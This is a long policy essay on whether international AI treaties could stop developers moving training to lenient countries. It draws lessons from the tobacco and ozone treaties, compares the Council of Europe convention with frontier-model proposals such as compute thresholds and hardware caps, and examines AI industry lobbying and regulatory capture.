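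Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Barrett's account helps to reconcile this with the importance of penalties. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country that loses access to a market can close its own market to the country responsible and no other. In 2003, for example, the European Union prepared tariffs on Florida citrus fruit and other politically sensitive products in response to illegal American steel tariffs, and the United States withdrew the steel tariffs before the EU imposed its own. A country cannot withhold clean air or a lower risk of catastrophe from a single free rider in this way.

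The review also found that effects were largest when measured from the date of signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the date a treaty took legal effect. Hoffman's team takes this as a sign that negotiations change what governments consider normal. Perhaps they do, but governments may also sign when they are already about to change their policy. Either way, the finding does not fit well with the emphasis on enforcement, because nobody can enforce a treaty before it takes legal effect.

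### The case for norms

Many scholars of international law doubt that penalties matter much. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls them the managerial school and criticises their view. The school's best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, observed that states mostly keep their treaties and are rarely punished when they don't. The school attributes most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. It argues that sanctions are expensive and that only powerful states can impose them, mostly on weak ones. It expects clearer procedures, technical help and openness about what each state is doing to achieve more.

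Other scholars put more weight on legitimacy. Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope argue, according to E-International Relations, that states feel bound by a rule when it meets certain standards of legality and they apply it together in practice. In a 1998 review, Simmons treats such normative accounts as one of four overlapping approaches to compliance, alongside those based on power, rational self-interest and domestic politics.

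The tobacco treaty offers these scholars some support. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that negotiation and ratification gave the treaty's rules credibility, which helped governments carry them out. No country faced a penalty for keeping logos on cigarette packs, yet 25 countries now require plain packaging. Parties also report shortages of staff and money, as the managerial school would expect.

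Downs and colleagues reply that states may comply so well because they choose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%, after which the orchestras make about as few mistakes as those of a rival district that made no cuts. A school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless could be wrong, because her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. They therefore measure a treaty's *depth*, the change it requires compared with what states would have done without it.

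They illustrate the argument with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to lower it. A deeper cut benefits both countries more, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the pattern should hold wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation.

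Both sides can be right about different problems. Norms and technical help can do a lot for tobacco control, because control already serves the country's interest and the obstacle is often a weak ministry or a strong lobby. They could also be enough for AI if governments care little about being ahead. But if governments see a large advantage in continuing development, a norm would have to lead them to give up something they badly want. Some norms achieve that, but the tobacco treaty offers little evidence of it, because parties have been slowest to act where the treaty threatens tax revenue or a state-owned company.

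### Tobacco, ozone and frontier AI compared

| | Tobacco | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly smokers and people near them | People everywhere | Users, for ordinary harms. Potentially everyone, for a catastrophe |
| What can move | Marketing, factories, leaf growing and lobbying | Factories and sales of chemicals | Staff, training, copies of models and online access |
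| How fast | Months for marketing, years for factories | Years for a new plant | Hours for a copy of a model, months for training, longer for a large data centre |
| How many producers | A few transnational companies, some state monopolies and many small firms | A few large chemical companies at first | A handful at the frontier, mostly in two countries, with others close behind |
| How visible a breach is | High for advertising and packs, low for smuggling and lobbying | Fairly high, because air samples reveal emissions | High for a public release, low for secret training |
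| What states gain by hosting | Taxes, jobs and export income | Modest income, partly replaceable by making substitutes | Income, scientific progress and military advantage |

AI is the harder case on most of these rows. The gains from hosting are probably the most important difference, because governments may believe AI could decide a war, and none believed that about CFCs. Cihon and colleagues point out that the states leading in AI are also among those most likely to oppose global rules. Any treaty must choose between wide membership and strict duties. Negotiators weakened the obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway.

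Being able to detect violations matters almost as much. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, eight years after the last countries should have stopped producing it, and air samples later pointed to eastern China. Nobody can sample an AI training run in this way. A large data centre is hard to hide, but from the outside it looks much the same whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

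Treaties are slow to make. The FCTC took 28 months to negotiate formally and another two years to take effect. Cihon and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol as a slower example, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A rule that names particular AI systems could be out of date before it became binding, so a treaty would need a quick way to revise its technical limits. The Montreal Protocol had one, and by 1998, eleven years after its adoption, the parties had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times.

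The small number of countries at the frontier is an advantage for an AI treaty. Barrett explains that two states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it if the other cheats. With three or more, the threat is less credible, because the injured states may prefer to renegotiate and continue cooperating. The 2022 review also found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects.

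In the first table, B gets 6 instead of 4 in the year it breaks an agreement with A. If A then abandons the agreement for good, both get 0 in every later year. B does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values each year's payoff at more than a third of the previous year's (2 / 6). Most governments are surely more patient than that. But the calculation assumes that A notices the breach promptly and that there are later years in which to respond. A secret programme, a lead that nobody can overtake or an irreversible catastrophe would each violate one of these assumptions. An agreement between two countries is also enough only while no third country can build the same systems.

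### Have AI developers moved?

The evidence so far consists mostly of threats and withheld products. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed safety law in California could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody learned whether they would have left. Like a cigarette maker's threat to relocate a factory, such warnings can influence a law even if the company never moves.

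In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection, not catastrophic risk. Meta changed where it would release the models but not where it developed them. Withholding a model can protect Europeans from harms caused by using it, but it doesn't stop someone outside the EU from using the same model in an attack.

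AI developers have moved training more to get chips than to avoid safety rules. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They used the data on rented servers with American chips that export controls kept out of China. This was relocation in the strict sense, and it didn't require building a data center. It shows that training can move quickly when the hardware is already available elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how a large developer would respond to a safety law.

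There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its main training to escape a safety law, but developers have had few strict laws to escape. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of these jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

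Moving would not help a developer much against the EU's AI rules either, because they apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based. A company can avoid them only by giving up European customers. This reach is an advantage over most tobacco laws, which apply in the country of sale and leave a company free to behave differently elsewhere. But the rules only influence developers that want to sell in Europe. A government laboratory or a group that releases a model anonymously would lose little by giving up that market.

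A developer may also be able to comply with European rules without changing what it does elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documents only to European customers. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for these models requires safety measures in the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would probably apply its measures worldwide. If so, a strict rule in one large market could raise standards elsewhere instead of causing companies to relocate. This reply is more convincing for safeguards that developers build in during training than for filters they can switch off in another country.

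### When a rival catches up

A dangerous capability can appear in another country without any company moving there. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it later. The estimate compares open and closed models, not countries, and the open ones may be further behind in practical use than on standard tests. Still, it suggests that a leading developer that stops for safety reasons cannot count on others staying far behind.

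Suppose all the leading developers in country A stop for a year, while rivals in country B are four months behind and continue at the same speed. The rivals reach A's level after four months and have the capability for the remaining eight. If engineers leave A because of the pause and help the rivals catch up in three months, relocation has added only one month. The rivals would have had the capability for the other eight months even if nobody had moved. This limits what A's pause can achieve, but counting it as leakage would repeat the mistake of blaming advertising bans in rich countries for all the growth of smoking in Asia.

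The four-month gap may also be a poor guide to what would happen during a pause. Rivals learn from the leaders' published research and can train on answers from the leaders' models, so the rivals might slow down once they had no one to follow. A's pause would then gain more time than the example suggests. But a rival that sees a chance to take the lead may spend more and go faster.

Developers that might move to B and rivals that have always been based there need different rules. A country can discourage its own developers from moving by applying its law to them wherever they train their models, as the failed American bill of 1998 would have done for cigarette marketing. That law would not reach the rivals. Only B's government can restrain them directly, so the treaty needs B as a member, even if B has no leading developer when negotiations begin.

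## Do proposed AI treaties guard against relocation?

An AI treaty could copy the tobacco treaty's method of starting with general duties and adding stricter protocols later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) makes a detailed case for such a framework convention on AI and compares it with the more traditional approach of negotiating a separate treaty for each issue.

### What the tobacco record suggests

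Villalobos and Maas argue that governments in a tense political climate will accept vague duties more readily than detailed ones. The FCTC's wide membership supports this argument. But tobacco control could spread without the United States, whereas an AI treaty without US membership would not cover many of the leading developers.

Villalobos and Maas also hope that a single convention would prevent rival ones. Without it, they think, the United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules light enough to protect their lead, and China might then lead the excluded countries in a second treaty that stressed sharing AI's benefits. The FCTC kept tobacco control in one treaty, but its parties don't all follow the same rules, because only about 40% of them have joined the Protocol on illicit trade. An AI convention with nine optional protocols would give each member a choice of 512 combinations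 (2⁹), and a developer could look for a member that had skipped the protocol on training.

General duties usually set a minimum and let ambitious governments go further. Villalobos and Maas cite the FCTC's article on tax as an example, yet most countries have failed to make cigarettes less affordable. Villalobos and Maas recognise that some governments will do only the minimum. Weak AI rules in one country could endanger all the others, so the minimum matters more for AI than for tobacco, and the freedom to exceed it matters less.

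They also see an advantage in waiting. Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. At first they know too little about its effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. Protocols let states set up institutions early and settle the details later. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. But waiting helps only if a lack of knowledge is the obstacle. Cigarettes are an old technology, yet the FCTC's parties have put off a decision on regulating their contents since 2021.

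Protocols can also take a long time to come into force. By Villalobos and Maas's count, the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The biodiversity convention's Cartagena and Nagoya protocols took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention, but the tobacco Protocol took 13 years. Nele Matz-Lück, a legal scholar they cite, suggests that protocols are slow because states tend to choose a framework convention when they are deadlocked, and are likely to be deadlocked over the protocols as well.

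Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention that is broad in scope but sets firm duties wherever states already agree. It would prohibit some types or uses of AI, and an international institution would check compliance from the start. It would list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It could also make access to markets and some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

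The FCTC already mixes firm and loose duties, and many parties have not carried out even the firm ones. The hybrid convention would also include outside verification and economic incentives, which the FCTC lacks. These are more promising than the mix of duties.

States may struggle to agree on firm duties that restrain anyone. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which states committed themselves to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some systems should be off limits. One of their candidates for a ban is highly advanced AI that could plan far ahead. But companies could earn a great deal from a system that plans and carries out long tasks, so a government that voted for "safe" AI may well refuse that ban.

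### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to make AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not yet bind anyone. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union in May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. The FCTC needed 40 ratifications to take effect.

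The requirement for entry into force is so low that the convention could take effect without any country that hosts a frontier developer. For example, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and the EU could bring it into force together. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, as with the FCTC, and China has not signed it.

Other states can join later only if the existing parties agree unanimously, and Villalobos and Maas expect many not to join because they had little part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the text. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income. None came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, so Malaysia, where Chinese engineers trained AI on rented servers in 2025, was not among them.

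More ratifications would do little to prevent relocation, because the convention exempts the activity most likely to move. Villalobos and Maas list exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and work done before deployment, which includes training. The exception for private actors is partial, because a party can apply the convention's principles to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen. The EU declared that it would apply the convention through its AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. A developer that trains a model in a non-party and never offers it in Europe therefore has no duty under either the convention or the Act.

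### Proposals for frontier models

Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges in 2024. According to Villalobos and Maas, it aims to share AI's benefits, reduce severe global risks and ensure that decisions about AI's future are legitimate and effective. Scholefield and colleagues report that it has nine possible protocols. Under the convention, only an international joint laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate methods of safety and control existed.

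A joint laboratory would weaken one motive for relocation. Governments want to host developers partly to get ahead of other countries, and a member gains no lead if all members share the most advanced laboratory. A government outside the convention could still try to attract developers. Officials would also have to judge a model's risk before anyone had built it.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the *conditional AI safety treaty*, uses a trigger that officials can measure. It would apply to any model whose training takes more than a set number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Government AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. They or other public bodies would test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes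 found the risk unacceptable, the treaty's parties would have to ensure that the developer paused. To be effective, the treaty would need the United States and China as parties, and it would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

The institutes would find it hard to judge that risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify an AI system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model that can answer questions about biology, for instance, may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed a treaty of their own, want developers to provide evidence of safety instead. American nuclear regulators can ask for this evidence in numbers,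 with a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor core is damaged, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

This uncertainty could encourage relocation. Scholefield and colleagues think institutes under an international agreement would probably have to recognise each other's test results. If so, a government that wanted to attract developers could join the treaty and let its institute accept weak evidence. Other members would have to accept the approval, even if their own institutes would have refused it. To prevent this, the treaty would need to let members challenge a result and demand a second test.

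Proposals differ on how much computation should trigger oversight. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and others 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest figure, which the EU's AI Act also uses, is 10,000 times the lowest. Any fixed limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. If a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and the amount needed halves every year, it will take only 10²⁵ in two years. Soon after that, a limit of 10²⁵ will no longer cover the model.

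Trager and others also propose restricting trade, much as the ozone treaty did. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards. To keep their certificates, these states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling AI chips through a "Compute Pause Button", which combines limits built into the hardware, a system for tracking chips and their buyers, and laws such as licences, export controls and production quotas. For example, a chip could stop working when it reached a cap on calculations or when its licence ran out. Most of the paper's eleven mechanisms come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Some of the mechanisms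 are not ready for use, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is much more critical of export controls. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and the report's contributors include staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The report argues that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and that they make countries less willing to cooperate. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations, with equal opportunities for all countries to develop and use AI. These are recommendations, not a draft treaty, so governments would still have to negotiate which states must join and how to treat those that don't.

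The table compares the convention that exists with four of the proposals.

| Agreement | Who must join | Non-parties | What is checked | Open-weight models and state projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five signatories, at least three of them member states | Have no duties, but their companies must follow local rules when they sell in a party's market | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Exempts national security, defence and work before deployment |
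| Villalobos and Maas' hybrid convention | Aims at all states, with no minimum number | Could lose access to markets and to some of AI's benefits | Compliance with the firm duties | Could ban systems that are easy to misuse |
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | The United States and China, to be effective | Face no set penalty | Models, developers and the supply of computing power | No rule on publishing weights. Ideally covers military models |
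| Certification plan by Trager and others | Strongest if the United States and China take part | Face restrictions on trade in AI products | Whether states meet international standards | Designed for civilian AI |
| Compute Pause Button | Intended to be global | Governments could restrict chip exports to them | Chips, their buyers and their use | Acts before release, so it also covers models that developers plan to publish |

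The conditional treaty gives safety institutes expensive work but has no rule on who pays for it. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to help states that lack experts, but these would need a budget too. Villalobos and Maas suggest broad commitments to share AI's benefits, which might persuade poorer states to join but wouldn't fund inspectors. An AI treaty that leaves funding for later would probably face the same shortages of staff and money that many FCTC parties report.

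The conditional treaty also has a gap on open-weight models, because it has no rule on publishing weights. Its security audits are there partly because a thief who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and publishing the weights gives everyone the same opportunity. An institute might find the risk unacceptable because a developer plans to publish, but the treaty would be much stronger if it required institutes to consider such plans.

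### A developer moves its training

Suppose a developer in country A, a party to one of these agreements, wants to train a model on 10,000 advanced chips without outside audits. It moves the work to a data centre in country N, a non-party. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second but averages 40% of that speed, so together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. The training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days and reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁵ after 100 days.

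That total is above all four proposed limits and the 2.5 × 10²⁵ at which Bilge would ban training altogether. But Al Ramiah and colleagues report that some proposals also limit the size of a computing cluster, for example to 10²⁰ operations a second. A developer would need 100,000 of these chips to reach that limit. A regulator that looked only for very large clusters would miss this run, so it must also count how long the chips are in use.

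Under the Council of Europe convention, nobody would have a duty to notice the move, because the convention does not cover training before deployment, even in A. Under the conditional treaty, A's government would probably notice if the chips left the country, because sellers would have to report sales and customs records would show the shipment. If the developer rented chips already in N, A would have to rely on payments, satellite images and N's electricity use, because N's cloud companies, unlike A's, would not have to report how much computing power their customers used.

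Even if A found the data centre, it might not learn what was happening inside. Scholefield and colleagues report that a safety institute may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The move would then deprive A's institute of the access it needs to judge the danger. The treaty also doesn't specify how A could respond. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives but include neither in the treaty's provisions.

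Under the certification plan, A and the other certified states would respond by restricting trade in AI products from N, which would have no certificate. Villalobos and Maas's convention could similarly close markets to N. If the developer expected to earn most of its income in those markets, it might return to A and accept the audits. The threat would not deter a developer that planned to sell to N's army or publish the model for free.

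Only the Compute Pause Button could stop the run. A registry would help officials trace the chips to N, and a cap built into the hardware could halt training on day 29, when the run reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Older chips without the cap would keep running, so Scholefield and colleagues warn that governments might have to phase out or refit hardware already in use.

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and hardware controls. With the methods available soonest, governments could therefore learn that chips had moved but could not stop the training. A treaty that took effect in the next few years would depend largely on N's cooperation, and N may have no means of intervening. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its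 findings.

### Where governments stand

The United States and China, the two governments the conditional treaty most depends on, announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but a dialogue creates no duty to audit a model or limit its training. The accord between the White House and AI companies is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking a treaty.

The UN General Assembly has set the terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the World Internet Conference. These bodies will study and discuss AI, and the panel could still prepare the way for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found that progress on climate change and biodiversity required shared scientific understanding.

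China has also promoted a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, reports that 29 states, including Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and that the number later rose to 38. The organisation will help these states exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research. It now exists alongside the Council of Europe convention, which partly resembles the split that Villalobos and Maas feared. But neither agreement focuses on frontier safety, so the split has not yet produced two competing sets of rules for training.

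In June 2026 the United States cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models of Anthropic, an American developer, for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). A treaty could restrict access selectively and guarantee it to members that accepted the treaty's checks. But the cut-off alarmed Europeans about their dependence on American technology, and EU leaders put "AI sovereignty" on the agenda of a summit planned for November. Cutting off countries that don't join a treaty could likewise lead some of them to build up their own developers, beyond the treaty's reach.

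Some researchers doubt that governments will agree on binding rules. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. They also cite researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, who expect meaningful coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want governments to require companies to report incidents now, so that reports of smaller harms can build support for a treaty before a large one occurs.

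### A few leading states or all of them?

A small agreement could restrain the most advanced developers without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree. Scholefield and colleagues report that some proposals consider a treaty between two states more feasible in the near term. PauseAI, for example, prioritizes the United States and China, followed by the EU. Two states could also enforce and revise their rules more easily than a large group could.

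The argument for a universal treaty is that developers can move to countries that have no frontier developer today. A host needs a large data centre and a government willing to leave the developer alone, but not experts who can build a frontier model. Countries left out of the negotiations also have less reason to turn such a developer away. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji on how international AI governance neglects the priorities of poorer countries. For many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more urgent than controlling its risks. A treaty that offers them only restrictions would make a foreign developer's promise of investment more attractive.

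For frontier AI, where a single lenient host could undo much of the benefit, it seems better to reverse the FCTC's approach and begin with strict duties for the few countries that can build the most dangerous systems. Possible hosts could then accept a narrower set of duties. A country such as Malaysia would register large data centres, admit inspectors and require data centre operators to identify big customers, but it would not have to test frontier models. In return it could receive guaranteed access to AI services and help paying for the checks. Schwab and colleagues similarly think that countries without a frontier developer can set up the practical arrangements for treaties that constrain such developers.

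Such an agreement should take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it, because a simple count of ratifications could bring it into force without either. Each would then have a veto, which it might use to exempt its armed forces. But other countries could start tracking who uses large amounts of computing power before the two ratify. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that governments now require cloud companies within their borders to identify their customers and report on their use.

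## Could a rule against industry interference work for AI?

An AI treaty would probably leave much of its detail to national law, as the FCTC does. Developers that lobbied well could then keep the rules weak in some countries and move their riskiest work there. An AI version of Article 5.3 would be meant to prevent this with a firewall between developers and the officials who regulate them. The argument for it is that developers profit from weak rules and have enough influence to get them. Under this argument, a firewall would reduce that influence, and the public would gain more from stronger rules than it would lose from officials giving up the developers' expertise.

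### Do developers profit from weak rules?

WHO's guidelines on Article 5.3 assume that the industry loses whenever tobacco policy succeeds. An AI rule need not reduce sales, because a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, fix what it finds and then sell the model.

A developer's interests still differ from the public's, because it would not pay for all the damage from an accident. Suppose a three-month safety test removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do US$100 billion of damage. The test is worth US$1 billion to society. But the developer could pay at most US$10 billion before going bankrupt, so the test is worth only US$100 million to the developer. If the delay costs it US$300 million, it will skip the test even though society needs it.

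But perhaps US$250 million of that cost comes from customers who would leave for faster rivals. If a law makes every developer wait, the delay costs only US$50 million, and the developer is better off with the law than without it. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a binding rule that it would not follow alone. Cigarette makers rarely have this reason to support regulation, because the whole industry loses customers when a law reduces smoking.

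Some AI companies have asked for slower development or binding rules, as have more than 1,100 employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813, a California AI bill. Critics doubt the companies' motives. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, among the industry's tactics. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports another explanation from a former congressional staffer, who said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

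The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have also accused companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they serve the accuser's own business. An economist they interviewed thought the theory didn't fit AI, where a training run can cost a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps most competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to protect themselves. A policy analyst interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought some companies truly agreed that public safety should come first.

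Records of a company's private lobbying could help settle this, since its public statements aren't enough. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If governments published what each company asked for, anyone could compare those requests with the company's public statements.

AI developers therefore have a real conflict of interest, but it is not "irreconcilable", the word the guidelines use for the tobacco industry's conflict. It is greatest when a rule would stop a model altogether, or when only one country adopts the rule and that country's developers lose customers to rivals abroad.

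### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic first registered to lobby the US federal government in 2023 and spent at least US$50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026 it spent US$2.11 million, about forty times as much. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent US$2.15 million and OpenAI spent US$1.53 million, according to the company filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The three companies spent US$5.79 million in total, though the headline uses a higher total from a watchdog group. The companies use different accounting methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

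These were record sums for all three companies, but Google regularly spends more than US$3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Spending is also a poor guide to results. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing doesn't even show whether a company supported or opposed each part of a bill.

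The industry has put far more money into elections, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The largest network, Leading the Future, has raised US$125 million from donors such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It wants a single national approach to AI regulation instead of separate state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put US$65 million into state races.

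Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The state bill would require developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the network began a multimillion-dollar campaign against him while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. An affiliated group announced US$10 million of advertising for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

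Bores was already running for Congress when the campaign began, and he lost his primary in 2026. According to federal election records examined in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, spent US$50.7 million on congressional primaries, including US$21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores.

Public First favours stricter regulation. Its affiliate, Public First Action, has raised US$80 million, about half of it from Anthropic. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given a related nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The side that wants lighter rules has more money, though Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he said, as Infobae reports, that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

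The industry has also lost important fights. New York enacted its law, and companies failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. By late October 2026, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Still, the campaign against Bores may deter other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, and a count of enacted laws would not capture that effect.

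### Lobbying on the EU's AI Act

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, high-level members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models. Companies had also tried to raise the amount of computation at which a model counts as advanced, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models.

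Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Birhane and colleagues also cite a report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker with each draft, until its human rights protections were optional. The code still contains safety measures for the most capable models, so the industry did not get everything it might have wanted.

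### Is this regulatory capture?

Wei and colleagues define *regulatory capture* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Heavy lobbying alone does not meet this definition, nor does a bad law that nobody in the industry sought. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in the United States and Europe, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. More of them feared weak rules, or none, than strict rules that would shut out competitors. The interviews predate the super PACs, so the experts' judgment is somewhat out of date.

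Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed and call capture an emergency. They sorted the industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. Two team members read each article independently. The two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the team gathered itself, but in only 3% of the 75 it sampled from Reuters. The most common mechanism outside public messaging was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Breaking a law is different from weakening it, so many of the 249 instances are not evidence of influence over policy. The team acknowledges that it did not measure how much capture occurs, so the study is more useful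 as a catalogue of tactics, which include moving to places with weak rules or enforcement.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the more specific claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. American agencies usually invite public comments before they issue a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared groups, controlling for comment length.

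Businesses cited less evidence than every group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as much as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work. The team found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

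A company may not need to cite sources if officials already treat it as the expert. The team also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, which may have removed some of the companies' evidence. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Most importantly, public comments don't show what companies say in private meetings.

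### What would a firewall stop?

Tobacco control researchers have counted the rules that governments adopted but haven't measured how much influence those rules removed, so we can't conclude from the record that a firewall works. Zhou, Jones and colleagues (2025), who ask what food policy could learn from Article 5.3, also note that the provision depends on national laws.

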